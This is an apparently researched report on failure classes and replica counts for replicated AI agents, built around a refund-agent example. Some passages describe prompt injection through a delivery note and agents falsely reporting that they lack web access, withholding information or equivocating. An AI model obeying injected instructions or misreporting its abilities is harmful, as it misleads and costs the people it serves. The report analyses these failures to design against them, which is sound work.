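# How replicated AI agents fail, and whether communication protocols can limit their failures

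## What are crash, omission and Byzantine failures?

Replication builds a reliable system from unreliable parts by having several components do the same job, so that the system keeps working when some of them fail. Aircraft controls and databases have relied on it for decades, and developers now replicate AI models and agents too. An agent is a program in which a language model reads messages, calls software tools and takes actions. How many copies a system needs depends on how the copies fail. Tolerating a copy that sends different answers to different parts of the system takes more copies than tolerating one that falls silent. Distributed computing, the field that studies programs on separate machines exchanging messages, therefore sorts failures by severity. The usual classes are crash, omission, timing and Byzantine failures.

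We can illustrate all of these ideas with an online shop that runs three copies of an AI agent, A, B and C, to decide on refunds. Each copy receives the customer's request and the order record, and must reply "approve" or "refuse" within ten seconds. The shop's rule allows a refund if the customer returned the goods within 30 days of delivery. A voter, a few lines of ordinary code in front of the payment service, collects the replies and releases the money when two copies approve.

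### Fault, error and failure

A component is any part of a system that receives inputs and delivers outputs, so each of the three copies is a component. Each is also a replica, because all three do the same job. The specification defines which outputs are correct for which inputs. In this example, it consists of the 30-day rule and the ten-second limit.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure occurs when the service a component delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the component's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

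Suppose B's copy of the refund policy misprints "30 days" as "60 days". The misprint is a fault. It lies dormant while every customer returns goods within 30 days or after more than 60. A return on day 45 activates it, and B's working notes now contain an error, the conclusion that this customer qualifies. Some errors go no further because a later step overwrites them or nothing uses the affected state. If B sends "approve", the error has reached B's output and B has failed. For the shop as a whole, B's failure is a fault in one part. A and C reply "refuse", the voter releases nothing, and the customer gets the correct decision. The same chain of fault, error and failure repeats at each level of a system.

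Now suppose that all three copies read the same misprinted file. They make the same error, the voter receives three approvals, and the shop pays. Avižienis and colleagues call such cases common-mode failures, in which related faults produce errors that the detection mechanism cannot tell apart. Every replica count in this field is based on a maximum number of simultaneous failures, and one shared misprint can cause more failures than that.

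Their taxonomy also includes a service that follows its specification but still fails, because the specification did not describe what people needed. A 30-day rule is easy to write out, but much of the work people give to AI agents has no such rule.

Failures differ in several ways. B's approval on day 45 has the wrong content, while a correct approval that arrives after twelve seconds is only late. The reply "cannot open the order record" shows that something failed, but the approval on day 45 gives no such sign. All recipients may see the same wrong reply, or some may see a wrong one while others see the right one. Failures also differ in their consequences, since a mistaken refund may cost the shop twenty euros or twenty thousand.

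### Failure semantics

A component's failure semantics are the ways the designer assumes it can fail. The specification should include them alongside the component's normal behaviour, because the rest of the system has to handle those failures.

The voter has to handle each kind of failure differently. If a copy can lose messages but never delays them, ten seconds of silence mean that no reply will come, so the voter can send the request again without keeping a record of the earlier attempt. If a copy can also be late, its approval for one customer may arrive while the voter is waiting for a decision on the next. The voter then has to number each request and discard replies with old numbers. If a copy can reply on time with the wrong answer, waiting and numbering won't reveal the error, so the voter has to compare replies from several copies.

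A design's assumption about how its components fail can be wrong. Engineers call the probability that a component, when it fails, fails in the assumed way the assumption coverage. The coverage a system needs depends on its use. Suppose one reply in a million from a copy of an agent is wrong, and in all its other failures the copy doesn't reply. A shop with a thousand refunds a day would get a wrong reply from that copy about once in three years, and might reasonably design only for missing replies. A marketplace with a million refunds a day would get about one wrong reply a day.

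### How the classes nest

In a crash failure, a component works correctly until it stops, and then sends nothing more. In an omission failure, it fails to send or receive some messages but otherwise works correctly. Every crash is therefore an omission failure in which the component omits every message from some moment on. If C's process dies at noon, the voter receives the same messages as it would if C kept running but all its messages after noon were lost. Not every omission failure is a crash, since a copy that loses one request in a hundred has omission failures but is still running.

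However, a crash with loss of memory falls outside the omission class, because it can cause wrong replies as well as missing ones. If C restarts without its record of the morning's refunds, for example, it may approve a second refund for the same order.

Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales distinguish send omission, where outgoing messages are lost, from receive omission, where incoming messages are lost. Receive omission can do more harm than it first appears to, because a copy that misses some messages may keep making decisions based on the rest. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2025) analyses general omission failures, in which a faulty party can lose messages in both directions. It gives a protocol for n parties that tolerates any number f < n of faulty ones and finishes in min{f+1, n−1} rounds of messages. With three copies, that means two rounds whether one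 or two are faulty. The protocol guarantees agreement only among the non-faulty parties, so a faulty party may reach a different decision, and nothing should act on that decision alone.

A timing failure is a correct output delivered outside the permitted time. An approval that arrives after twelve seconds is too late. One sent before a compulsory fraud check has finished is too early, which may be worse. If a missing reply counts as a reply with an infinite delay, every omission failure is also a timing failure. Some timing failures are not omission failures, because the message does arrive, as the twelve-second approval did.

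Byzantine failures are arbitrary behaviour. The class has no restrictions, so it contains all the others, and it adds two kinds of failure that matter a great deal for AI components. In a value failure, a component produces a well-formed output on time but with the wrong content, such as B's approval on day 45. In equivocation, a component sends conflicting messages to receivers that should all get the same message. For example, B equivocates if it sends "approve" to the payment service and "refuse" to the bookkeeping system. A software bug or a marginal voltage can cause Byzantine failures without any malice. Avižienis and colleagues use "Byzantine" only for failures that different users perceive differently, but most work on algorithms uses it for all arbitrary behaviour, as this report does below.

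The engineer and blogger Videla (2013), in *Failure modes in distributed systems*, takes much the same chain from a textbook on replicated real-time systems, in which each more severe mode includes the milder ones. A protocol that tolerates one class therefore also tolerates every class inside it. Cristian, Aghili and colleagues (1995), in *Atomic broadcast*, followed this order to derive a family of protocols, starting with omission failures, then adding timing failures, and then the Byzantine failures that message authentication can expose. Tolerating a milder class does not guarantee tolerating a more severe one, so a proof that a system survives crashes does not show that it can survive B's mistaken approval.

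The failure classes can't all be ranked from narrowest to broadest, because timing failures and value failures don't contain each other. A wrong answer that arrives on time is a value failure but not a timing failure, and the reverse is true of a correct answer that arrives late. Only the Byzantine class includes both.

### Agreement among replicas

The voter is a single program, so if it stops, refunds stop. It also compares one reply at a time, which is not enough when decisions depend on earlier ones. Suppose the shop has 100 euros left in its refund budget and two valid requests arrive together, X for 80 euros and Y for 50. A copy that handles X first approves X and refuses Y, while a copy that handles Y first does the opposite. Both copies have followed the rules, but their records of the remaining budget differ permanently.

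State machine replication removes this problem. The designer writes the service as a deterministic program, so the same command in the same state always gives the same result. The replicas start in the same state and execute the same commands in the same order, so their states stay identical. *uBFT* (Aguilera, Murat and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which a leader replica proposes an order, the others confirm it, and every replica then executes the commands on its own copy of the service.

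The replicas must still settle the order, and a protocol for this has to provide both agreement and liveness. Agreement means that no two correct replicas decide differently, and liveness means that the replicas eventually reach a decision. Either property is trivial to provide alone, since replicas can avoid disagreeing by never deciding, or avoid waiting by deciding without each other. Most protocols obtain agreement with a quorum, a fixed number of matching votes that a replica must collect before it accepts a decision.

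Liveness depends on what the designer may assume about time. In a synchronous system, message and processing delays have a known upper limit, so a replica can treat silence beyond that limit as a failure. In an asynchronous system there is no limit, so a replica cannot tell whether another is slow or has stopped. This matters for the fail-stop model, in which a component halts and the others can tell that it has halted. *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) shows that no one can implement this model in an asynchronous system, although one can build a model that the processes inside the system cannot distinguish from it. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had already proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash.

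Most practical protocols assume partial synchrony, which lies between synchrony and asynchrony. Message delays may be unlimited for a while, but after some unknown moment they stay below a bound. These protocols preserve agreement throughout and reach decisions once delays are bounded.

### How many replicas

Let n be the number of replicas and f the largest number that may be faulty. Under partial synchrony, a replica cannot wait for more than n − f votes, because the other f may never arrive.

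Tolerating f crash failures requires at least n = 2f + 1 replicas. With three replicas and one possible crash, a replica must be ready to decide on two votes. Any two groups of two out of three share at least one replica, and that replica does not vote for both "X first" and "Y first" in the same round, so two conflicting decisions are impossible. With only two replicas, each would have to be ready to decide alone, and a slow connection between them could lead them to decide on different orders. In general, two groups of n − f replicas share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members. That number must be at least one, so n must be at least 2f + 1. The argument does not require signed messages.

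The argument doesn't hold for Byzantine failures, because the one copy that two groups share may be faulty. Suppose C is faulty, A votes for "X first", B votes for "Y first", and the connection between A and B is slow. C sends A a vote for X and B a vote for Y. A now has two votes for X and B has two for Y, so they decide differently. A quorum of three would prevent this, but C could then block every decision by not voting.

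Adding a fourth copy, D, solves the problem. With n = 4 and f = 1, the quorum is n − f = 3. Any two quorums of three among four copies share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 copies. At most one of those two is faulty, so at least one correct copy belongs to both quorums. A correct copy votes only once in a round, so both quorums must be for the same value. Suppose D is faulty, A and B vote for X, and C votes for Y. D can complete a quorum for X, but if it also votes for Y, Y still has only two votes.

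The general case combines two inequalities. For liveness, the quorum size q can be at most n − f. For agreement, any two quorums must share at least f + 1 replicas, so that at least one of them is correct, which gives 2q − n ≥ f + 1. Substituting q = n − f into the second inequality gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 3f + 1.

The overlap protects agreement but does not guarantee a decision. If A and B vote for X, C votes for Y and D stays silent, no order has three votes. The protocol then starts another round, usually with another leader, and carries forward any order that may already have had a quorum. Partial synchrony ensures that some round eventually lasts long enough to finish.

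The figure of 3f + 1 is older than these protocols and first appeared under different assumptions. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport studied interactive consistency in a synchronous system without signatures. Each processor holds a private value, and all correct processors must arrive at the same list of values, in which the entry for each correct processor is its true value. Three processors cannot do this if one of them is Byzantine. Suppose C receives "day 45" from A as the return date, while B reports having received "day 28" from A. Either A sent two different dates or B misreported what A sent, and C cannot tell which. Lincoln and Rushby restate the solution for m faulty processors in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* (1993). It takes m + 1 rounds of messages and at least 3m + 1 processors.

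Signatures change the result for synchronous systems. If A signs its messages, B can forward the signed "day 28" to C, and C then has proof that A sent two dates. The correct replicas can agree on a sender's value no matter how many others are faulty, though the problem is trivial when fewer than two are correct. Under partial synchrony, signatures do not reduce the 3f + 1 replicas required, because the proof may arrive after C has had to decide. Aguilera and colleagues note that the requirement does fall to 2f + 1 if some trusted part of the system prevents equivocation and the replicas can pass on verifiable evidence of who sent a message.

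The shop's original voter also needs only 2f + 1 copies to tolerate f Byzantine failures. It waits for f + 1 matching replies, at least one of which must come from a correct copy. Since at most f copies fail, at least f + 1 correct ones remain to supply those replies. The replies don't need signatures if the voter can identify which copy sent each one, and they can take any length of time as long as they eventually arrive. However, the voter must work, correct copies must give identical outputs, and every copy must receive the same requests in the same order. The previous arrangement needs a fourth copy to settle that order without a trusted party.

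| Arrangement | Failures | Timing | Signatures | Replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted voter takes the first reply | Crash | Replies arrive eventually | Not necessary | f + 1 |
| Trusted voter compares outputs | Byzantine | Replies arrive eventually | Not necessary | 2f + 1 |
| Replicas agree among themselves | Crash | Partial synchrony | Not necessary | 2f + 1 |
| Replicas agree among themselves | Byzantine | Partial synchrony | Do not lower the count | 3f + 1 |
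| Replicas distribute a sender's value | Byzantine | Synchrony | None | 3f + 1 |
| Replicas distribute a sender's value | Byzantine | Synchrony | On every message | f + 2 |

### The hybrid fault model

Most real failures are milder than the worst case, so always designing for the worst case wastes replicas. In 1988 Thambidurai and Park proposed a model that divides faults by what the receivers can observe. A benign fault is one that every correct receiver recognises, such as a malformed message or a reply from C that never comes. A symmetric fault delivers the same wrong value to every receiver, as when B sends "approve" to everyone on day 45. An asymmetric fault, which is the full Byzantine case, delivers different values to different receivers, as when B sends "approve" to A and "refuse" to C.

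The model keeps the synchronous setting without signatures. With a asymmetric, s symmetric and b benign faults at once, an algorithm of m + 1 rounds needs

n > 2a + 2s + b + m, where m ≥ a.

The designer fixes m in advance. If every fault is asymmetric and m = a, the condition becomes the classical n > 3a. For a fixed m, each extra benign fault requires one more replica and each extra symmetric fault requires two. An extra asymmetric fault requires three if m must also rise by one. Six copies of the refund agent can tolerate only one fault if the design treats every fault as Byzantine. With m = 1, they can tolerate one asymmetric and two benign faults together, because 2 + 2 + 1 is less than six.

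When Lincoln and Rushby tried to formally verify Thambidurai and Park's algorithm, they found that it was flawed, despite a published proof of correctness. They published a corrected version in 1993 with a computer-checked proof. The correction did not change the classification of faults, but the error is a reason for caution about informal proofs in this area, where an algorithm has to handle every combination of faults and message contents.

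When a sender has a symmetric fault, the algorithm makes all correct receivers adopt the value it sent, even if that value is wrong. The bound does not reflect this limit of the symmetric class. If B distributes "day 28" as the return date and the true date is day 45, every correct copy records "day 28" as B's value. The copies can correct the date only by comparing B's value with values from other sources, and only if most of those sources are right.

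## What counts as a failure for an AI component?

Every class of failure assumes a specification, but most of the work people give to AI agents has no specification that a program could check. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of agents to networks of computers, and lists failures as a point where the parallel is weak. Classical models of distributed systems often assume well-defined failure modes, while a language model's failures can be errors of meaning and can be probabilistic.

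*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) represents the specification as a function V(x, s), which equals 1 if a proposed action x is valid in situation s and 0 if not. V is a device for analysis. A machine may be unable to compute it, so a real system may only be able to approximate it, for example with tests, formal checks or human rulings. The quality of that approximation determines what "failure" can mean for an AI component.

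### Tasks with a checkable answer

For some tasks a program can compute V, for example by comparing a return date with a delivery date or checking that a timetable has no clashes. Failure then has its ordinary meaning, and every replica that runs the check gets the same result. He and Yu point out that an ordinary agreement protocol can require a value to pass such a check before the replicas adopt it. However, software can pass all its tests and still contain a defect that no test covers.

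Answers to benchmark questions can be checked in a more limited way. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every query has a well-defined true answer and counts every other response as incorrect. Researchers can use an answer key to count failures after a run, but the agents don't have the key while they work, and in everyday use there is usually no key. A benchmark's failure rate therefore includes many failures that the running system could not have detected.

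### Tasks with many acceptable answers

The shop might also ask its three copies how to settle a complaint about a scratched table. Its policy allows a repair, a replacement or a discount. A copy fails here if its output is outside this acceptable set, so a difference between two copies is no longer evidence of failure. If A offers a repair, B a replacement and C a discount, all three have worked correctly, but no two replies match, so the voter releases nothing and the service stalls.

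Some outputs differ only in wording. He and Yu handle these with a canonicalisation function, which maps all outputs with the same practical effect to one representative so that a program can count them as equal. They assume this function is deterministic and leave that assumption to be justified for each application. Outputs with different practical effects, such as a repair and a discount, still count as different.

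The shop can avoid the problem by having one copy propose a remedy and the others say only whether the policy allows it. Similarly, replicas in He and Yu's basic model endorse or reject a single submitted action, or abstain. Several actions may be valid in the same situation, so a correct approval does not show that the approved action was the only valid one, or the best.

### Tasks judged by people or by consequences

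Other tasks have neither a checking program nor an answer key. It may take months to learn whether a treatment plan was right, and people may disagree about whether ethical advice was good. Failure then means an unfavourable judgement or a bad result, and the system may have to act before anyone knows of it. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026) discusses clinical agents that share cases from their experience with one another, but only those that score high enough for usefulness. This filter depends on a reliable score, even though the true outcomes may arrive late.

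The standard for failure can also depend on whom an agent works for. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act for different principals, the people or organisations they represent. If a buyer's agent reveals the highest price it may pay, it has failed the buyer, even if the sale goes through and the seller is pleased. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore judge each agent against its own principal's constraints and the rules of the exchange. They score three things separately: what the computing environment recorded, whether the final document or transaction is correct, and how the agent behaved in its messages. An agent can leak confidential data while preparing a correct document, and a single score for the run would not show the leak.

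### How common behaviours fit the classes

The table classifies seven behaviours by their effect on whoever receives the agent's output.

| Behaviour | Usual class | What can change the class |
|---|---|---|
| The process dies | Crash | After a restart with lost memory, the agent may send wrong replies |
| No reply before the deadline | Omission, or timing if the reply comes later | The agent may already have carried out the action |
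| Truncated or malformed output | Omission, if the receiver recognises and discards it | A truncated output that still looks complete is a value failure |
| Refusal of a legitimate request | Omission | It is correct service if the specification permits it, and a value failure if the receiver reads it as a decision |
| Confident wrong answer | Value failure | It is also equivocation if the agent owed all receivers one answer and they get different ones |
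| Obeying injected instructions | Byzantine | A particular injection may cause only silence or one wrong value |
| Different answers to different peers | Equivocation | It is correct service if the peers asked different questions or have different rights to know |

Timeouts are harder to classify for agents than for programs that only send messages, because agents also act through tools. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a timeout that occurs after a server has begun or even completed an action, but before its response reaches the agent. If a refund agent retries after such a timeout at the payment service, the customer may be refunded twice. The voter would detect only a missing reply, even though the shop had made a wrong payment. Checking the account before retrying does not always prevent this, because the reading may be out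 of date. An action with several steps can also return a success code when only some of them have taken effect.

Malformed output is among the easier behaviours to handle. If the shop's format allows only "approve" or "refuse", a reply that breaks off after "appr" matches neither, so the voter can treat it as a missing reply. In the hybrid fault model this is a benign fault. A list of 40 suspicious orders that stops after the 25th is more dangerous, because it may look like a complete list of 25.

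The specification matters most for classifying refusals. Suppose C answers a refund request with "I can't help with decisions about payments". If the shop requires a decision on every request, C has omitted one, and the voter can continue with A and B. If the shop's rules require agents to pass suspected fraud to a human, and this request looks fraudulent, C has behaved correctly and any copy that approved the refund has failed. If the voter's code searches each reply for a negative and records C's sentence as "refuse", C's reply is counted as a vote against the customer, which is a value failure.

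A refusal can look like an omission but contain a false statement. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe an agent that reported it had no web access because its browser tool was unavailable, although it could fetch pages through a shell script. Other agents tend to accept such a false report and stop trying.

Most outputs that people call hallucinations are confident wrong answers. *LAAF* (2026) defines a hallucination as fluent, well-formed output that the input, the retrieved documents or the world do not support. How confident the output sounds is not a reliable guide to whether evidence supports it. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) adds that such output passes to other modules and agents without an error signal.

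Whether a hallucination counts as a component's failure also depends on where the designer draws the component's boundary. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents four incidents of fabrication in one production system. In all four, the model continued its input fluently, as it was trained to do, but the surrounding software had filled that input with material such as error logs and old alerts. If the component is the model alone, the fault arguably lay outside it, but if the component is the whole agent, including the software that assembles the model's input, then it failed. The wider boundary suits replication better because the voter receives only the agent's output and must handle errors in it whatever their cause.

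Injected instructions are text that an attacker places where an agent will read it, such as "approve all refunds for this address" in a delivery note. The agent may then do anything the attacker asks that it is able to do, so only the Byzantine class is sure to include the resulting failure. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework, links instructions hidden in material an agent reads to five failure modes, including withholding information, ignoring other agents and drifting away from the task. If all three copies read the same delivery note, one injection can also cause a common-mode failure.

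Agents can give different answers to different peers without intending to deceive them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that an agent may respond differently under identical conditions, because generating text involves random sampling. If B generates a separate reply for each of two recipients, it may approve a borderline refund in one and refuse it in the other. This is equivocation only if B owed both recipients the same message. For example, a negotiating agent that quotes a price to one customer and withholds it from a competitor may be following its principal's instructions.

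### Is a wrong answer a crash or a Byzantine failure?

Three papers from 2026 put an honest wrong answer in three different classes. The choice of class determines how many replicas a design needs.

He and Yu define a separate class, the epistemic fault, as a semantically incorrect judgement by a replica that follows the protocol and does not equivocate. The replica may endorse an invalid action, reject a valid one, abstain when the protocol needs its support, or assign the action to a semantic class other than the one the evidence supports. In their example, several AI validators examine a request to give a service account write access to a production system. Each validator authenticates correctly, answers in time and signs one vote. A quorum approves the request, although the change breaks a rule that keeps systems separate. He and Yu prove that agreement alone cannot establish that a decision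 is valid.

They also distinguish coherent from dispersive epistemic faults. Coherent faults converge on the same invalid result and can get it approved. Dispersive faults are scattered among wrong answers, rejections, abstentions and timeouts, so they can block a valid action but do not gather enough votes for an invalid one. This definition of an epistemic fault is very broad. It includes timeouts, even though they affect the vote in the same way as ordinary omissions.

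Lee and colleagues count both honest error and malice as Byzantine. Their "faulty" agents follow the protocol but give incorrect answers because of internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty. Their "adversarial" agents depart from the protocol and may lie or send different messages to different neighbours. Lee and colleagues group the two types together because the other agents can't tell them apart. Shekkizhar and colleagues support this reasoning with evidence from their runs, in which agents sometimes said that a document had not been provided when another agent had it. An outside observer could not tell such a mistake from deliberate deception without the environment's logs.

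The definition is difficult to apply consistently. It counts an agent as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in any round, but in their experiments Lee and colleagues label agents by model, treating the two that run on a weaker model as faulty. The stronger agents also began with wrong answers to about a fifth of the mathematics problems, so under the definition they would be Byzantine on those problems too. Lee and colleagues partly allow for this by describing faulty agents as temporarily Byzantine, since discussion may correct them.

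He and Yu accept that counting epistemic faults as Byzantine may be safe, but they object that it hides the difference between errors that get an invalid action approved and errors that only delay a valid one. It can also require more copies. Suppose the shop expects at most one malicious copy and two honestly mistaken ones, and its copies reach agreement among themselves under partial synchrony. Counting all three as Byzantine gives f = 3 and requires ten copies. Counting only the malicious copy gives f = 1 and requires four, but the design then needs some other protection against the two mistaken copies.

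The dispute is about what a designer may assume about the errors. The shop can estimate the rate of honest mistakes from past cases, but a malicious copy can fail at the worst possible moment. He and Yu therefore treat epistemic faults with probabilities and Byzantine faults as the worst case. This distinction weakens when an adversary chooses the questions. A fraudster who learns which refund requests confuse the model will submit many of them, and an error rate measured on ordinary customers will no longer apply, even though every copy is still honest.

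*Beyond Federated Learning* calls an agent's hallucinations a novel form of Byzantine failure because they look plausible and may occur together in agents with similar architectures. According to the paper, this would violate the independence that Byzantine protocols assume. But the classical proofs don't assume independence. They hold even if faulty components send plausible false messages and collude, as long as no more than f components are faulty. Independence matters when a designer estimates how large f has to be, and that estimate may be far too low if all the copies share a weakness.

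*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the same small task to several models and takes the answer with the most votes. The paper treats model errors as crash faults, the mildest class, because they are "incorrect but not adversarial". It concludes that 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f faulty ones, where Byzantine faults would require 3f + 1.

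Classifying model errors as crashes is mistaken, although 2f + 1 can be the right number of agents. Crashes and Byzantine failures differ in how the component behaves, regardless of its intentions. A crashed component sends nothing, while a component with a wrong answer sends it. If model errors were crashes, every answer that arrived would be correct. A trusted voter could then take the first one, and f + 1 agents would be enough without a vote. The Six Sigma Agent has to vote because some of the answers that arrive are wrong.

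A protocol designed for crashes would not catch those answers either. If three refund copies run such a protocol with A as leader, A might wrongly conclude that a return on day 45 qualifies and propose "approve". B and C would confirm that they have received and stored the proposal, and "approve" would become the decision. Neither B nor C would compare the proposal with its own conclusion, because the crash model assumes that a running leader is correct. The model requires 2f + 1 copies so that any two quorums share a member, which prevents conflicting decisions but does not ensure that a decision is right.

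A majority vote among 2f + 1 replicas tolerates f wrong answers if all receivers see the same values. The shop's original voter meets this condition automatically because it is the only receiver. Replicas that exchange answers meet it if each sends the same answer to everyone, because they then all count the same votes.

The hybrid fault model gives the same number. If all faults are symmetric and m = 0, its bound becomes n > 2s, so three copies tolerate one wrong answer. If the wrong answer can be asymmetric, then a and m are both at least 1 and the bound becomes n > 3, so the shop needs a fourth copy.

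The majority argument also requires correct answers to match and wrong ones to be in the minority. Patel and colleagues assume that each task has a single correct output and that anyone can determine objectively whether an answer is correct. This excludes the scratched table and most tasks that only people can judge. The paper also assumes that errors are independent and that agents which err do not systematically choose the same wrong answer. Under the second of these assumptions, the probability that all the wrong answers are identical is at most 1/(|Y| − 1), where |Y| is the number of possible outputs. A refund decision has two possible outputs, "approve" and "refuse", so |Y| = 2 and the limit is 1. The assumption then offers no protection, because any two copies that are wrong give the same answer.

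### How failures are distributed in practice

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems. The team collected more than 1,600 traces (complete logs of runs) from seven software frameworks. Expert annotators studied 150 of these closely, and the team derived 14 failure modes from their notes. The annotators' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After checking a language model's annotations against human labels, the team used the model to annotate traces on a larger scale.

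The 14 failure modes fall into three categories. Problems of system design, such as disobeying the task specification, account for about 44% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input, accounts for about 32%. Inadequate verification of results accounts for the other 24% or so. These percentages are shares of the labelled failures, so they do not measure how often runs fail.

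The categories are also of little help in deciding how many replicas a system needs, because they sort failures by where in the work they arise, not by what a receiver observes. For example, withholding information may be an omission, while an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning is usually a value failure. In most of the modes, the agents are still running and sending messages, so a design that handles only crashes would probably miss most of these failures.

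Later users of the taxonomy have had some trouble applying it. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) derived four categories from it and asked three trained annotators to choose the main one for each failed run, but their agreement was only 0.62 (kappa). *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that one of its three case studies, a forecasting team that settled on a midpoint, did not fit any single mode cleanly.

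Two other studies describe failures in terms closer to the failure classes of distributed computing. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that about 75% of failures were silent, meaning that no system error occurred and the problem could be seen only by inspecting the output. Missing or underspecified outputs made up about 48% of all failures, and wrong facts or names about 28%. Both percentages depend on a language model's judgement. When the team gave three further models the same final responses and reference answers, the models sometimes classified the same failure differently.

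*MASLab* (2025) found many more detectable failures. It examined the error logs of AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must first list, in a fixed format, the agents to recruit. With a 14-billion-parameter model, format errors that prevented any final answer caused 57% of the failures on a mathematics benchmark and 53% on a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions. The team chose this case because its results stood out, so these shares are probably higher than usual. Still, they show that the mix of failures depends heavily on the model and the required format.

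A request can succeed technically while the application receives something useless or wrong. Software that monitors only the infrastructure will miss these silent failures, so *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy for gateways that route requests to several model providers, includes silence as a separate dimension.

Two studies from October 2026 extend this work. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in which agents built on open-weight models debated their answers. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the team analysed the 3,211 that had lasted more than one round. Each run could receive several labels from a taxonomy of failures. Failures to recover from an error or take up a correction appeared in 94.9% of the analysed runs, and failures in reaching a group decision in 83.4%. As a check, three people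 each annotated a random sample of 200 failed runs without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed labels.

Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that had ended correctly, using an annotation method that concealed the outcome. They found at least one error in 91.2% of them, so a group can make errors and still reach a correct answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed runs, appearing in 35% of each. Recovery failures appeared in 37% of successful runs and 94% of failed ones. The 94% figure is less informative than it looks, because a group that makes a mistake and ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, not recovered from it.

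Shekkizhar and colleagues study agents with separate principals, which earlier taxonomies left out, and use newer commercial models. They derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios and grouped them into four categories: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verification, and conduct. No agent in any run fetched a document again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim. A value failure in one agent could therefore pass to the next unchecked, even when the evidence to expose it was available.

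These studies do not establish a general failure rate for AI components because they count different things. *LAAF* reports the same problem for hallucinations, where studies use such incompatible definitions, prompts and subject areas that no overall frequency is defensible. A designer who needs the assumption coverage of a particular agent has to decide which outputs count as correct, then measure the coverage on the intended task.

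## Can a communication protocol limit how a component fails?

If a component is an ordinary deterministic program, a protocol can make its Byzantine failures look to the other components as if it had only stopped or lost some messages. The faulty component can still send anything, but the protocol has the others ignore any message it should not have sent, so such a message has the same effect on them as a missing one.

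Limiting how a component can fail is useful because a system can tolerate milder failures with fewer replicas and simpler algorithms. Imposing the limit requires extra messages, extra replicas or trusted hardware, and researchers have worked out these requirements for many cases since the 1980s. Their results all depend on receivers being able to check something about a message, so we have to ask which of these checks still work for AI agents.

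### Echo broadcast

Echo broadcast prevents equivocation from doing damage. Suppose the shop has four copies of its refund agent, A, B, C and D, one of which may be faulty, and D must tell the others its decision on a request. A copy that receives D's decision sends all the others an echo, a message that repeats what it received. It echoes only one decision per request. It delivers the decision, meaning it accepts and acts on it, only once it has three matching echoes, counting its own.

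Now suppose that D is faulty and sends "approve" to A and B but "refuse" to C. A and B echo "approve", and C echoes "refuse". If D also echoes "approve" to everyone, "approve" has three echoes and all three correct copies deliver it, including C, which had received "refuse" from D. If D sends no echo, "approve" has two echoes and "refuse" has one, so no copy delivers anything. If D echoes "refuse", each decision has two echoes, and again no copy delivers anything. D can therefore get "approve" delivered or prevent delivery, but it cannot make the correct copies deliver different decisions.

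The protocol relies on the same overlap between quorums as Byzantine agreement, so it needs n ≥ 3f + 1 copies and n − f matching echoes. With four copies, one broadcast takes three messages from D and twelve echoes, while a simple broadcast takes only three messages. The echoes also add one message delay.

However, some recipients can deliver a decision while others deliver nothing. If D echoes "approve" only to A, for example, then A delivers the decision while B and C do not. A protocol that allows this provides a weaker guarantee, called consistent broadcast. Aguilera and colleagues use a variant of it in uBFT to stop a faulty leader from proposing different orders to different replicas.

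Bracha's reliable broadcast removes the unevenness by adding another step. A copy that has three matching echoes sends a "ready" message to everyone. A copy that receives two ready messages for the same decision sends its own, even if it lacks the echoes, and a copy delivers after three ready messages. If A delivers, at least two of its three ready messages came from correct copies, which sent them to everyone. Every correct copy therefore sends a ready message, so all of them deliver. This step adds another twelve messages. Bracha used this kind of broadcast to convert algorithms that tolerate crashes into algorithms that tolerate Byzantine failures in asynchronous systems with 3f + 1 processes, as Aguilera, Ben-David and colleagues note in *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019).

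Echo broadcast does nothing about a value failure. If D wrongly concludes that a return on day 45 qualifies and sends "approve" to everyone, the others echo and deliver it. In the terms of the hybrid fault model, the protocol rules out only asymmetric faults.

### Building a processor that stops when it fails

The system has to compare results to catch a value failure. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) shows how to build a fail-stop processor from ordinary processors that may fail in arbitrary ways. A fail-stop processor must halt before an error becomes visible to other processors, and they must be able to detect that it has halted. Part of its storage must also survive so that another processor can take over its work.

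No finite amount of hardware can always meet this definition, because enough simultaneous failures will disable any detector. Schneider therefore builds a k-fail-stop processor, which behaves correctly unless more than k of its parts fail. It runs the program on k + 1 processors and keeps copies of the surviving storage on 2k + 1 others. Other processors can see the program's results only by reading this storage, so the system needs to check for errors only when the program writes to it.

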